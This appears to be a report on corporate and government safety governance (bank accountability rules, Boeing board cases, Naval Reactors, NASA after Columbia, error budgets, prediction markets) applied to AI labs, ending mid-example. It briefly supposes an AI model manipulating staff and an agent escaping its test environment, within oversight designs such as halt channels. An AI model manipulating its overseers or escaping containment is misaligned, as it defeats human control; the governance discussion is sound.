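Penalties were rare. Between January 2016 and late 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority opened investigations into 26 people, and most of the completed cases concerned breaches of older rules. In about four and a half years, firms reported disciplining senior managers in 16 cases, out of roughly 7,850 senior posts. The authority had never formally rejected a candidate, although in the year to September 2020 it approved 1,146 applications and firms withdrew 98. Firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018, but the authority could not tell whether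 the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent.

These numbers could mean that the threat of punishment works or that nobody takes it very seriously. The clearest benefit seems to come well before any punishment. Supervisors can ask which manager will fix a problem and name that manager in a letter to the bank. About 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

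Some people worried that firms would choose candidates who resembled their predecessors, because regulators were more likely to approve such candidates. The rule could change who gets the job, as could a stronger veto for Anthropic's officer.

The regime has survived with some trimming. In its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the Prudential Regulation Authority says it is widely thought to have made financial firms safer. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*, the government and regulators still want to halve the burden it places on firms while keeping individual accountability.

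### Boeing's directors and the duty to monitor safety

Delaware law requires directors to oversee the company but makes them personally liable only if they fail in bad faith. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas, 2021) explains that directors can fail either by never setting up a system for reporting the company's "mission-critical" risks to the board, or by setting one up and then not monitoring it, for instance by consciously ignoring warnings. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company.

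Courts used to dismiss early almost all shareholder claims that directors had failed to oversee their company. In 2019 they let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The shareholders obtained more than 44,100 internal documents and argued that the directors had no real system for overseeing aircraft safety.

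In September 2021 the court allowed the claims against the directors to go ahead. At that stage a judge decides only whether the shareholders' account, if true, could support a claim. According to that account, no board committee had the job of overseeing aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks, and engineers' warnings never reached the board. After the first crash, management took a week to notify the directors and then told them they did not have to attend the meeting about it.

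The judge inferred that if the minutes did not mention safety, the directors had not discussed it. This gives boards a good reason to keep proper records. However, the court also treated one director's comments as evidence that some directors knew they were failing in their duty. After the second crash, that director had urged the board to take safety more seriously and described how another company did it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the next director with such doubts not to put them in writing.

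Boeing's directors settled in November 2021. The company received $237.5 million, and the settlement included an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, a new safety organisation reporting to that committee and the chief engineer, and at least three directors with relevant expertise. A chief aerospace safety officer also began to brief the full board twice a year. The court's two rulings describe the change:

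| | Before the crashes, according to shareholders | From 2022, according to company records |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible committee | None specifically for aircraft safety | Aerospace Safety Committee, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| Full board | Safety was not a regular agenda item | Directors discussed safety at every meeting |
| News of serious incidents | No reliable route to the board | Reports due within 24 hours or as soon as practicable |
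| Staff concerns | The internal complaints system had no link to the board | Regular updates on a reporting programme called Speak Up |

### The door plug

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Nobody died. Investigators found that factory workers had opened the plug for a repair, left no record of opening it, and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place.

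The new committee had plenty of information about production problems. Zurn's (2026) ruling in a second shareholder lawsuit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, lists reports on defective parts from a major supplier, repairs to faulty work, jobs done out of sequence, missing tools and poor production records. In October 2023 the board approved a $100 million investment to support the supplier, which built about 70% of each 737 MAX. Several of the reports concerned the kind of disorder that led to the accident, but none gave the directors information about this aircraft or any sign that such an accident was likely.

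In December 2023, a month before the accident, the committee learned that employees had submitted fewer reports through Speak Up than in the previous year. The factory might have had fewer problems, or employees might have stopped believing that problems were worth reporting. Directors cannot tell which from the total alone. They would have to visit the factory or send someone to ask.

An expert panel convened by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, published its findings in February 2024. Congress had ordered the review after the earlier crashes, and the panel did not investigate the door plug. It found a disconnect between senior management and other employees on safety culture. Some employees also doubted that the reporting system would protect them from retaliation. Boeing's new committee and safety officer had improved communication between senior managers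 and the board, but the weak point was communication between managers and the factory floor.

One accident does not prove that the reforms failed, since the committee may have prevented others. But 23 meetings and a chief safety officer were not enough to ensure that workers recorded a repair.

Shareholders sued again, claiming that the board had ignored warnings. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they also claimed that it had approved production targets the company could not meet safely or lawfully. In August 2026 the same judge dismissed the case. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) points out that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety. The firm's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that the new committee and its reports also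 counted in the directors' favour.

The two rulings are consistent because the directors in the first case apparently had no system for overseeing safety, while those in the second had one that did not prevent an accident. Delaware law requires a good-faith effort, and according to Weinstein and colleagues the system need not be effective. The duty therefore gives a board a strong reason to create a safety committee, but a much weaker reason to check whether the committee's information is good.

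### What carries over to AI companies

The directors' duty applies most directly, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. A court would probably regard the risk of a severe model accident as mission-critical for either company. Directors who never asked for reports on internal deployment would have a weak defense if a model did serious damage inside the company. But these lawsuits compensate the company for its own losses. If a model harms thousands of strangers and costs its developer little, shareholders have little to recover, and the victims would need a different kind of claim.

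The bank studies support giving a responsible officer direct access to the board. Even if the true benefit is a small fraction of what Aebi and colleagues estimated, it takes a lab very little effort to let the officer brief directors regularly without the chief executive in the room. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, so the title alone no longer distinguished a careful bank from a careless one. Outsiders would therefore learn more from how often a lab's safety committee meets, or how the officer's pay and rank compare with those of the people who build the models.

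The banks' risk measures are much harder to carry over to AI companies. Share prices give researchers about 250 observations per bank every year, and banks have long records of loans that went bad. A risk officer can show a trader what a similar bet lost in 1998. AI companies have had incidents but few precedents for the worst outcomes, so a safety officer has to argue from tests and reasoning, and the chief executive can always reply that the tests were unrealistic. Tail risk also measures what shareholders lose, but the worst harm from an AI model could fall mostly on other people.

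The lack of precedents makes it difficult to judge an officer even in hindsight. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year under a weak officer and a 1% chance under a strong one. After ten years, about 82% of companies with weak officers would have avoided a catastrophe, compared with 90% of those with strong officers. Even though a weak officer doubles the annual risk, a clean record provides very little evidence of which kind of officer a company has.

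Banks and Boeing also have regulators with long experience of inspecting them. Britain's regime depends on supervisors who know the firms well enough to tell which manager to question and what to ask. A lab cannot create such a supervisor for itself, but it can copy the map of responsibilities. At Anthropic, such a map could have shown who had to check the filters on contractors' platforms, and the officer would have known whom to ask before approving the February Risk Report.

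## Central command: the US naval reactor programme as a model for AI

The risk officers at banks and the safety committee at Boeing oversaw work that other people ran. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, known as Naval Reactors, makes one person responsible for both running the work and overseeing its safety. Its director is in charge of designing and building the reactors, training the crews, and writing and enforcing the safety rules. Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer who later became an admiral, founded the programme in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. The programme has never had a reactor accident, so other organisations that handle dangerous technology often study it.

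### One director, two departments

Rickover needed authority in both the Navy, which designed and operated the ships, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear research, so he set up a joint programme and ran both halves of it. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan made this personal arrangement a formal requirement through Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982). The order requires the same person to head the reactor work in the Navy and in the Department of Energy, which had taken over the commission's role. The director can be a civilian or an officer, but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion.

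The director of the US naval reactor programme serves an eight-year term. The Navy and energy secretaries appoint the director with the President's approval, and both must agree to end or extend the term. A Navy secretary therefore cannot dismiss the director alone over a late submarine.

In the Navy, the director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations, the service's most senior officer. Under the U.S. Code's section on the *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*, the director also reports to the energy secretary through the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. The director can also go directly to the Navy secretary or the energy secretary. Congress has confirmed the arrangement several times, most recently in December 2025. A one-sentence law, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), keeps Reagan's order in force "until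 changed by law", so a later president cannot revoke it alone.

### The safety record

By the end of 2024, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years, each equal to one reactor operating for one year. Its ships had travelled over 177 million miles on nuclear power. *Access anywhere, anytime* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) gives the distance as more than 179 million miles.

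Radiation doses have also fallen. Mueller, Caskey and Bradford (2026), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*, report that the total dose to staff in 2025 was about 2% of the 1966 peak, although the Navy now has 17% more nuclear ships. In 1967 the programme limited each worker to 5 rem of radiation a year, 27 years before this became the federal limit. Nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1980. According to Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, all the ships and bases together release less long-lived gamma radioactivity near shore each year than occurs naturally in the harbour water that one submarine displaces.

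After 7,600 reactor-years without an accident, the true accident rate is probably lower than one per 2,500 reactor-years. If accidents happened at random at that rate, there would be only a 5% chance of a record this long without one. But the record alone is not enough to show that the true rate is ten times lower.

The programme's safety record also covers only reactors, not whole ships. It leaves out the loss of two nuclear submarines with everyone aboard, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, because neither counts as a reactor accident. Central command alone cannot explain the record either, since the Soviet navy also had it and still suffered several deadly reactor accidents.

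### Safety without a separate safety department

*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, which the programme's then director gave to a House committee in 2003, describes safety as "mainstreamed", meaning that everyone is responsible for it in their own work and no separate department has to impose it on the rest.

Engineers in the naval programme first work out which solutions to a problem are technically acceptable, and only then look for one that fits the budget and schedule. If none fits, the director asks for more money or time. An officer who works alongside production, such as Anthropic's, usually gets involved later, when the model may be finished and a refusal is expensive. The naval approach also makes it harder for an engineer to assume that catching mistakes is the safety department's job. Bowman quoted Rickover's view that responsibility "can only reside and inhere in a single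 individual".

Naval Reactors also kept a small group of full-time safety analysts, so it did not rely entirely on everyone doing the right thing. The analysts maintained the computer models for safety analysis, tracked past problems and checked that the rest of the organisation was not getting used to warning signs.

Central command works only if the director knows a great deal. In 2003, about 50 of the roughly 380 headquarters staff reported directly to Bowman. They included representatives at shipyards, suppliers and laboratories, so a shipyard manager could not easily keep bad news from headquarters. Captains of nuclear ships also had to report regularly on their reactors. Bowman received a copy of every recommended action before it went out, a practice Rickover began in 1949. If staff disagreed, they put both sides to the director in person before the decision.

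The senior managers under Bowman had spent an average of more than 25 years in the programme. Many engineers joined straight from college, and someone who helped design a component might be responsible for the whole system years later. Managers who expect to stay that long have a good reason to avoid shortcuts that could cause trouble later. The current director, Admiral William Houston, also goes to sea on submarines powered by the programme's reactors. *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (Houston, 2026) mentions that he led the sea trials of two submarines in 2025.

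Mueller and colleagues describe several layers of checking below the director. Shipyards audit their own radiation work, the director's representative at each yard has at least one assistant who audits that work full time, and headquarters sends inspectors. Radiation technicians have the authority and the duty to stop anyone whose way of working could lead to a fault.

Outside agencies have also reviewed the programme. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found that the controls at one naval shipyard protected workers adequately. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, spent 14 months reviewing the programme's Energy Department sites and concluded in 1991 that the programme's laboratories measured and reported radiation accurately.

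### What the programme costs

Naval Reactors depends heavily on its director's judgement. Bowman made the final decision on every headquarters hire and every officer who entered the programme, and Houston still interviews hundreds of officer candidates. A good director can maintain high standards this way, but a director with a blind spot might keep choosing people who share it. Bowman assured Congress that nobody feared reprisal for disagreeing, which may well have been true, but the director is not the best source for that claim.

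Until 1982 the director also had no fixed term. Rickover left at 82, and *Naval Nuclear Power*, an unofficial history of the nuclear fleet, says that the Navy secretary, John Lehman, pressured him to go. The director now serves an eight-year term, which gives the government a regular chance to choose somebody else without accusing the director of anything.

Secrecy is harder to fix. Naval reactor designs are military secrets, and the programme sets its own safety standards, whereas an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses civilian plants. Outsiders learn about naval radiation mainly from reports that the programme's staff write and its director approves. Mueller and colleagues cite reviews from 1983 and 1991, which are now decades old, and write that the Environmental Protection Agency has "previously" monitored US harbours independently, with results consistent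 with the Navy's.

The programme's table of radiation injury claims shows why independent figures would help. In 2020 staff found that their data from the Department of Veterans Affairs were incomplete and added 73 claims, of which the department had granted 43. Since 2023 they have left new veterans' claims out of the table because they think the department grants them without scientific justification. The table lists 73 successful claims in the programme's history, but the department granted 128 in 2025 alone.

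The Navy has a reasonable medical argument for leaving claims out of its count, since 89% of the 2025 claims involved lifetime doses below 1 rem, and it discloses the omission in a footnote. However, the Navy is deciding which injury claims against itself to count.

A good record can also discourage scrutiny. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the National Nuclear Security Administration reviewed its own management in light of the accident. It left Naval Reactors out because the programme's safety record was already well established.

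### What the Columbia inquiry recommended

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing 81.9 seconds after launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers decided the images were not needed, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had come off on earlier flights. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), each safe return made NASA's managers more inclined to treat the foam as a maintenance problem.

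The Board also blamed the way NASA had organised safety. The shuttle programme decided how much safety oversight it needed and then paid for it, so the safety experts' jobs depended on the people they were checking. One safety official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles in different parts of NASA and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The shuttle programme manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety but had only one person on the programme manager's safety staff.

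For comparison, the Board looked at three organisations that had largely avoided accidents: Naval Reactors, the Navy's SUBSAFE programme and the Aerospace Corporation. The Navy set up SUBSAFE two months after losing the submarine Thresher, to prevent flooding in submarines. The Aerospace Corporation independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. The Board credited it with helping reduce the failure rate to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, though military and commercial rockets may have differed in other ways.

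The Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's technical standards. Only this authority could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a standard. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In a discussion published by the Department of Energy, a speaker describing the Board's reasoning said that programme managers would have to ask someone else for a waiver, a check the Board had seen work in the Navy.

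The Board and Bowman agreed more than it first appears about the lessons of the naval programme. The Board wanted to separate technical authority from the people running the shuttle, while Bowman warned against leaving safety to a separate department. But the Board also wanted the engineers who own the technical requirements to be responsible for safety, not just an office that watches them. The director of Naval Reactors runs everything to do with the reactor, while other Navy officials buy the rest of the submarine and the fleet decides where to send it. The director therefore has central command over the reactor, but is also independent of the people trying to deliver the submarine on time and can refuse them.

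In an AI company, the closest equivalent to Rickover would be a head of model development who is fully responsible for safety but not for revenue or launch dates. A chief executive who has to raise money, please customers and beat competitors is in a position more like that of NASA's shuttle manager.

### What NASA did

NASA had started comparing its safety practices with the Navy's before the accident, and NASA (2003) published a report on Naval Reactors the month before the Board's report. Later that year NASA set up an engineering and safety centre that could investigate problems independently of the shuttle programme. In 2005 NASA's chief engineer became the independent technical authority and delegated decisions to specialists outside the programme. NASA soon found this awkward, and in 2006 it began to delegate the authority through the directors of its field centres, so that the authority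 was closer to the people doing the work.

The new arrangement faced a serious test that summer. Foam had come off again on the first flight after the accident, and both the chief engineer and the head of safety recommended against launching the next one. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that NASA might lose the shuttle to foam but not the crew, who could wait on the International Space Station for rescue. The two officials did not appeal, and the flight returned safely.

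The decision was at least very different from the one in 2003, because the objections reached the top, everyone knew who had overruled them and why, and there was a plan in case Griffin was wrong. But the Board had wanted a technical authority whose permission the programme needed, and the head of the agency could still approve a flight without its agreement. The shuttle flew until 2011 without losing another crew.

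### Founders who control the votes

Some AI companies already have one person at the top whom nobody inside the company can remove. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through a special class of shares with ten votes each. In 2025 he held about 61% of the votes while owning about 13% of the company. Elon Musk founded xAI and now controls it through SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026. He holds most of the votes in SpaceX. Both founders can therefore choose the directors who are supposed to supervise them. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, share their voting majority and do not choose most of the directors.

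In its first safety framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce, and left that judgement to senior leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) wrote in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that xAI's draft framework, from the same month, was the only one so far to name the tests the company would use, but noted that xAI had not decided which scores would trigger action. In August 2025 xAI added some thresholds and said it would make particular people responsible for particular risks.

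Better thresholds would help staff know when to raise an alarm, but a founder with a majority of the votes could still change the framework, or replace the directors with ones who would remove any officer who tried to enforce it.

The founders have the authority of a naval director but few of the limits. Neither founder has a fixed term, and nobody outside the company had to confirm that they were technically qualified. They also profit from the product. A founder could build a staff like Bowman's, whose members have long careers and direct access to the top, but could just as easily get rid of it.

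### A single government project with a board above it

Hastings-Woodhouse was mainly concerned with a more drastic kind of central command, in which the US government takes over AGI development and runs it as one project. Hastings-Woodhouse considered what would make such a project safer if it happened, without saying whether the government should do it. The main answer was a board that can overrule the people in charge.

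Congress would create the board by law and give it binding authority. Its members would be civilians who understand catastrophic AI risks, which many machine learning researchers have not studied. The project would need the board's permission to train a model with a new level of computing power or to use a trained model for particular kinds of research. The board would judge only the technical safety of these steps and would leave diplomacy and military strategy to others.

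The board would vote before training, between the main stages of training, before internal deployment, and whenever a model was to get access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, and a supermajority would have to accept it. On a board of five where four votes are needed, any two members could hold a model back. On OpenAI's committee, by contrast, a member who wants a delay appears to need the support of a majority.

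It may be impossible to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designers to show that their design would have less than one large core meltdown in 10,000 years. Even the naval programme's 7,600 reactor-years without an accident are too few to demonstrate this, so designers also rely on well-understood physics. AI developers lack both comparable operating experience and a comparable scientific understanding of their models. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the project would therefore probably have to pause.

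In an emergency, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run without waiting for the board, by telling a designated contact person. That person would have no dealings with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might then have an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, it would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. Requiring approval for longer pauses would limit the harm a saboteur could do by stopping work for no reason. The President could also order a halt through the same contact person.

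Hastings-Woodhouse suggests getting urgent warnings to senior leaders by copying CRITIC, a US system for sending critical intelligence to the President. CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than an hour in its first year.

Other parts of the plan resemble the second and third lines of defence in a bank. One team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint but have no say in whether to go ahead, which would give it less reason to bias its estimates. Internal auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether the safety measures worked. Staff could also raise disagreements through a formal dissent channel. A panel from outside their chain of command would have to try to resolve each disagreement, and a stand-in could present the case to keep the dissenter anonymous.

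A single project would remove the pressure from rival American companies, but not the fear of China. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, later blamed its lack of caution on exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress. The plan therefore keeps the people who track foreign AI projects separate from those building the American one, because the builders might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

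The board's independence is the weakest part of the design. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing its members much like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. In June 2025, three months before the paper appeared, President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners. If a president can also dismiss members of an AI board, a supermajority rule gives limited protection against a president determined to go ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a central project could concentrate power dangerously but does not address most of that problem.

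### Who can stop the person in charge?

A single leader can make an expensive decision quickly. A founder with a majority of the votes could cancel a nearly finished model immediately, without asking investors or fearing dismissal, and presumably does not want to die in an AI catastrophe. A committee might take longer because its members disagree about whose job it is to decide.

But leaders' ability to decide quickly helps only if they hear about the problem, and before the Hugging Face break-in they apparently did not. Naval Reactors, OpenAI's 30-minute rule and the plan for a government project all let people close to the work stop it first and explain afterwards. Any system of governance could include this power. Central command is more useful for the next decision, whether to turn a short stop into a long and costly one.

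Leaving that decision to individuals also makes companies' behaviour more varied, because founders probably differ more from one another than committees do. This variation matters because one company's caution usually cannot offset another's recklessness. A cautious company cannot make its competitors pause, and any one of them can release a dangerous model alone.

Suppose three companies each have a model that could cause a catastrophe if released. Under committees, each company has a 20% chance of releasing its model, and they decide independently. The chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Now suppose each company has a founder in control. Two would never release the model, and the third has a 60% chance of releasing it. The average is still 20%, but the chance of at least one release rises to 60%. The numbers are invented, but whenever one release is enough to cause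 the harm, uneven chances across companies make it more likely than equal chances with the same average.

The same reasoning favours a single project if there are no others. With one decision to make, a leader with a 20% chance of getting it wrong creates a 20% risk rather than 49%. Safety then depends on that leader and on whoever can remove them. If rivals abroad continue, much of the benefit disappears.

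The naval programme handles removal better than founder-controlled companies do. Two secretaries who do not work for the director can end the appointment early, but only if both agree, which guards against a rash dismissal. After eight years they must decide whether to extend it. A founder could accept a similar limit by giving up the right to choose the board members who oversee safety. The founders who most need this limit probably would not agree to it, so the law would have to impose it, or investors would have to demand it when the company needs their money.

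## Prices, budgets and bets inside a company

An admiral or a founder with full control still has to find out what is happening several levels below. Market designs leave more decisions to the people who already know this, and are meant to give them a reason to decide well. Companies have tried this with budgets for failure, tradable allowances, betting and executive pay. The best-documented cases involve website outages, greenhouse gases and spacecraft parts, so we can learn more from them about what these methods need to work than about how well they would prevent an AI catastrophe.

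### Google's error budgets

Google judges its product developers largely on how fast they release new features, and its site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Gmail running, on how rarely those services fail. Every release can break something, so the two groups disagree about how much testing is enough. Google's *Embracing Risk* points out that when teams settle this informally, the result may reflect only who negotiates better. Google instead uses an error budget, a kind of risk budget for outages.

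Product managers set a reliability target for a service. If the target is 99.9%, the service may fail 0.1% of the time, or 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month according to Google's *Availability Table*. A monitoring system measures the failures. Developers can keep releasing new versions while some of the 43.2 minutes remain. Once the minutes are used up, launches stop until reliability recovers. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working.

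*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out how this might work for an online game. During a freeze, the team may still release security fixes and the most urgent repairs. The team must investigate any single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget. If people disagree about the calculation or what to do about it, the chief technology officer decides.

The budget gives developers a reason to police themselves. A team with 40 minutes left can risk a quick release, but one with two minutes left will want more tests, because another failure would delay its own next launch. Google adds that this relies on the reliability engineers having the authority to stop launches.

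Resetting the budget on the first of each month can weaken the rule, because a team that exceeds its budget on the 28th may face almost no delay. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, therefore recommend measuring the budget over the last 30 days instead. They also warn that developers who keep writing features during a freeze tend to cause a burst of failures when they release everything afterwards. For emergencies, they suggest a "silver bullet", which lets product managers override the freeze on rare occasions, followed by an inquiry into why they needed to. At an AI company, managers would probably most want to exempt the newest and most capable model, which is also the one most likely to be dangerous.

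Google's reliability leaders no longer think error budgets suit every kind of failure. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a 2024 article for the computing association USENIX, Falzone and Treynor Sloss argue that some losses, such as privacy breaches, must never occur, so the budget for them is zero. They also describe a 2021 outage. Software that trims unused computing capacity received figures that understated a critical service's usage, so it scheduled a cut to that service's capacity. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a warning.

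### Trading at BP and on the Cassini spacecraft

If teams can trade allowances, those that can reduce a problem cheaply will reduce it more. The oil company BP tried this with greenhouse gases. In 1998 it promised to cut its emissions to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010. BP's Morgheim describes a pilot scheme followed by full trading from January 2000, in which business units exchanged rights to more than 1.5 million tons of emissions in the first year. In 2002 the chief executive, Lord Browne, announced that BP had met its target eight years early and at no net cost, according to ACHR News' *Energy Company Cuts Greenhouse Gas Emissions by 9 Million Tons* (2002).

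Trading probably explains only part of BP's emissions cuts. Victor and House (2006), in *BP's emissions trading system*, interviewed the managers and traders involved and found that no money changed hands when units traded permits. The scheme mainly made managers aware of cuts that would save money anyway. It also worked like a "safety valve", because BP let the market operate only until the cost exceeded what the company would tolerate. A limit on catastrophic risk that worked this way would stop applying when safeguards were most expensive, which is when a company is most tempted to skip them.

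The teams that built scientific instruments for the Cassini mission to Saturn, launched in 1997, traded with one another for the money, mass, electrical power and share of the data link they needed. On most projects, a manager keeps a reserve of these and hands it out when teams run short. Matson (2010), in *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation*, explains from experience as the mission's project scientist why this works badly. Teams hide what they have saved in case the manager takes it. Those that run out early get help, while those that struggle on may find the reserve empty. Wessen and Porter (2013), in *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad*, add that teams ask for more than they need and appeal against any refusal because they have little to lose.

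Cassini's managers gave the teams the whole reserve, about 15%, and let them trade it. They promised that any instrument delivered on time and within its allowance would fly. A team could swap spare kilograms for watts, or lend money it did not need until a later year. A broker and a computer program helped arrange exchanges among three or four teams at once. Three senior managers could veto trades.

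All 18 of Cassini's instruments flew. Wessen and Porter report that for the mission's twelve instrument development teams, costs grew by less than 1% and total mass fell by 7%. Kosmann (2017), in *On Coming In Under Budget and On Performance*, found that 26 sets of NASA science instruments cost an average of 74% more than initially allocated. Cassini's initial allocations seem to have included the reserve that other projects hold back, which makes its cost growth look smaller, but a 15% reserve cannot explain so large a gap. However, Kosmann knew of only one other spacecraft, Terra, that had used the method, and managers willing to try it may have been unusually good anyway.

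The Cassini teams also traded things that anyone could check. A manager who doubted an instrument's mass, for example, could weigh it. Matson's main lesson was that uncertainty about the goods or the rules "kills" the system. *Using computerized exchange systems to solve an allocation problem in project management*, a study prompted by the mission, showed in laboratory experiments that different trading rules produce different results.

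### Google's betting markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. If a contract that pays $1 is selling for 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of the event at about 30%. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* tells the history of two such markets for Google's staff. Its author, Dan Schwarz, built the second one.

Google's prediction market, Prophit, opened in April 2005, and about 20% of employees placed bets over the next three years. They competed for $10,000 in prizes each quarter, and the market's questions covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals. The prices were well calibrated, so roughly 70% of the events priced at 70 cents came true. But traders were too optimistic about Google, and people who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make similar bets. The market therefore reflected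 far fewer independent opinions than it had traders, much like a committee whose members share a briefing.

Prophit changed at least one decision. Google's executives had been trying for six quarters to fill a senior post, and employees' bets implied very little chance that they would meet the next deadline. One executive joked to staff about the "lack of brown-nosing at this company". The executives then made some hard decisions and filled the post on time.

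Prophit's creators saw the staff version as a trial for a public product. Online betting was mostly illegal in the United States, so Google lobbied for an exemption. But after the financial crisis, officials were reluctant to loosen rules. The team gradually left, and the last markets paid out in 2011.

Schwarz opened the second market, Gleangen, in April 2020. By late 2022 about 15,000 employees had placed bets, but few managers were willing to put resources into it. That year the market ran a contest on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with questions such as when Google would add one to Gmail. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, which surprised Google's top executives much more than it surprised the staff who worked on such models. Schwarz concluded that the contest should have asked about Microsoft and OpenAI instead. Managers can use a forecast about a competitor without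 embarrassing anyone inside the company.

Schwarz had already collected engineers' forecasts of safety metrics at the self-driving car company Waymo, including the chance of a collision during a particular manoeuvre. A vice president agreed that the forecasts would help divisions share information, but explained that the division wanted to restrict that information. No manager would support the project.

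Like Google, other companies lost interest. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a 2021 report published by the forecasting group Samotsvety, lists more than two dozen large companies that had tried internal markets, most of which used them only briefly. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, who wrote the report, accept that the forecasts are often good. In one study of three firms, the markets' forecasts had a mean squared error up to 25% lower than the experts'. At Siemens, a market predicted that a software project would miss its deadline while the usual planning tools still showed that it could be met.

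Yagudin and colleagues nevertheless advise companies against internal prediction markets, with a few exceptions. Questions precise enough to settle are often useless to managers, and betting takes up staff time. They roughly guess that Google's first market cost $1.5 million in wages, though the figure could be anywhere from $50,000 to $15 million. Markets also embarrass managers by exposing their poor forecasts, and an employee who has bet that a project will fail has a reason to want it to fail. Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why.

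Giving employees a reason to hope for failure is a more serious problem when the failure is a safety incident. An engineer who had bet that an incident would happen would profit from leaving a fault alone. A lab could ban people from betting on systems they control, but those people know the most about them. The safest use of an internal market seems to be anonymous bets, with small prizes, on warning signs that appear within weeks, such as whether an agent will escape its test environment in the first month of internal deployment. Anthropic launched an internal market for decision-makers in 2024, according to Schwarz.

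### Microsoft's pay for security

In 2024, after a scathing US government report on its security failures, Microsoft declared security its top priority and tied senior leaders' pay to it (Warren, *Microsoft overhaul treats security as 'top priority' after a series of failures*). The effect of tying pay to security depends on how much money is at stake.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, received about $96.5 million for the year to June 2025, mostly in stock, with a cash bonus of only $9.5 million. According to *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, 70% of his target bonus depended on financial results and 30% on the board's assessment of operational performance. For other executives the split was 50-50. If security counts as part of operational performance, the most Nadella could have lost over it was about $3.4 million, or less than 4% of the year's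 pay. A chief executive might still care about the public embarrassment, but the money alone would rarely justify delaying a profitable product.

Microsoft's October 2026 filing put Nadella's latest pay at $90.6 million. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* reports that he did not receive his full bonus because revenue fell at Xbox, the games division. The article does not mention security, so it does not show how much security counts toward his pay under the current terms.

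Bonuses can also reward the wrong thing. Wessen and Porter imagine giving air traffic controllers a paid week off whenever three near misses occur in a month, which would give tired controllers a reason to allow a third near miss after two. The opposite mistake, a bonus for few reported incidents, is easier to make and rewards people for not reporting them. An AI company would do better to pay staff for finding faults and fixing them quickly.

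### A risk budget for five launches

An AI company could combine Google's budget with Cassini's trading. In this invented example, the board allows the company's models at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If a one-in-a-million chance counts as one unit of risk, the budget is 100 units. The company plans five launches and gives each launch team 20 units, or a 1 in 50,000 chance. It can add the units because the chance of two catastrophes in a year is so small that it barely affects the total.

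Suppose two of the launches are a coding tool and a biology assistant, and each would carry 40 units of risk without further safeguards. Each team then has to remove 20 units. Removing a unit costs the coding team $100,000 and the biology team $1 million. The biology team therefore offers the coding team $400,000 each for 10 of its units.

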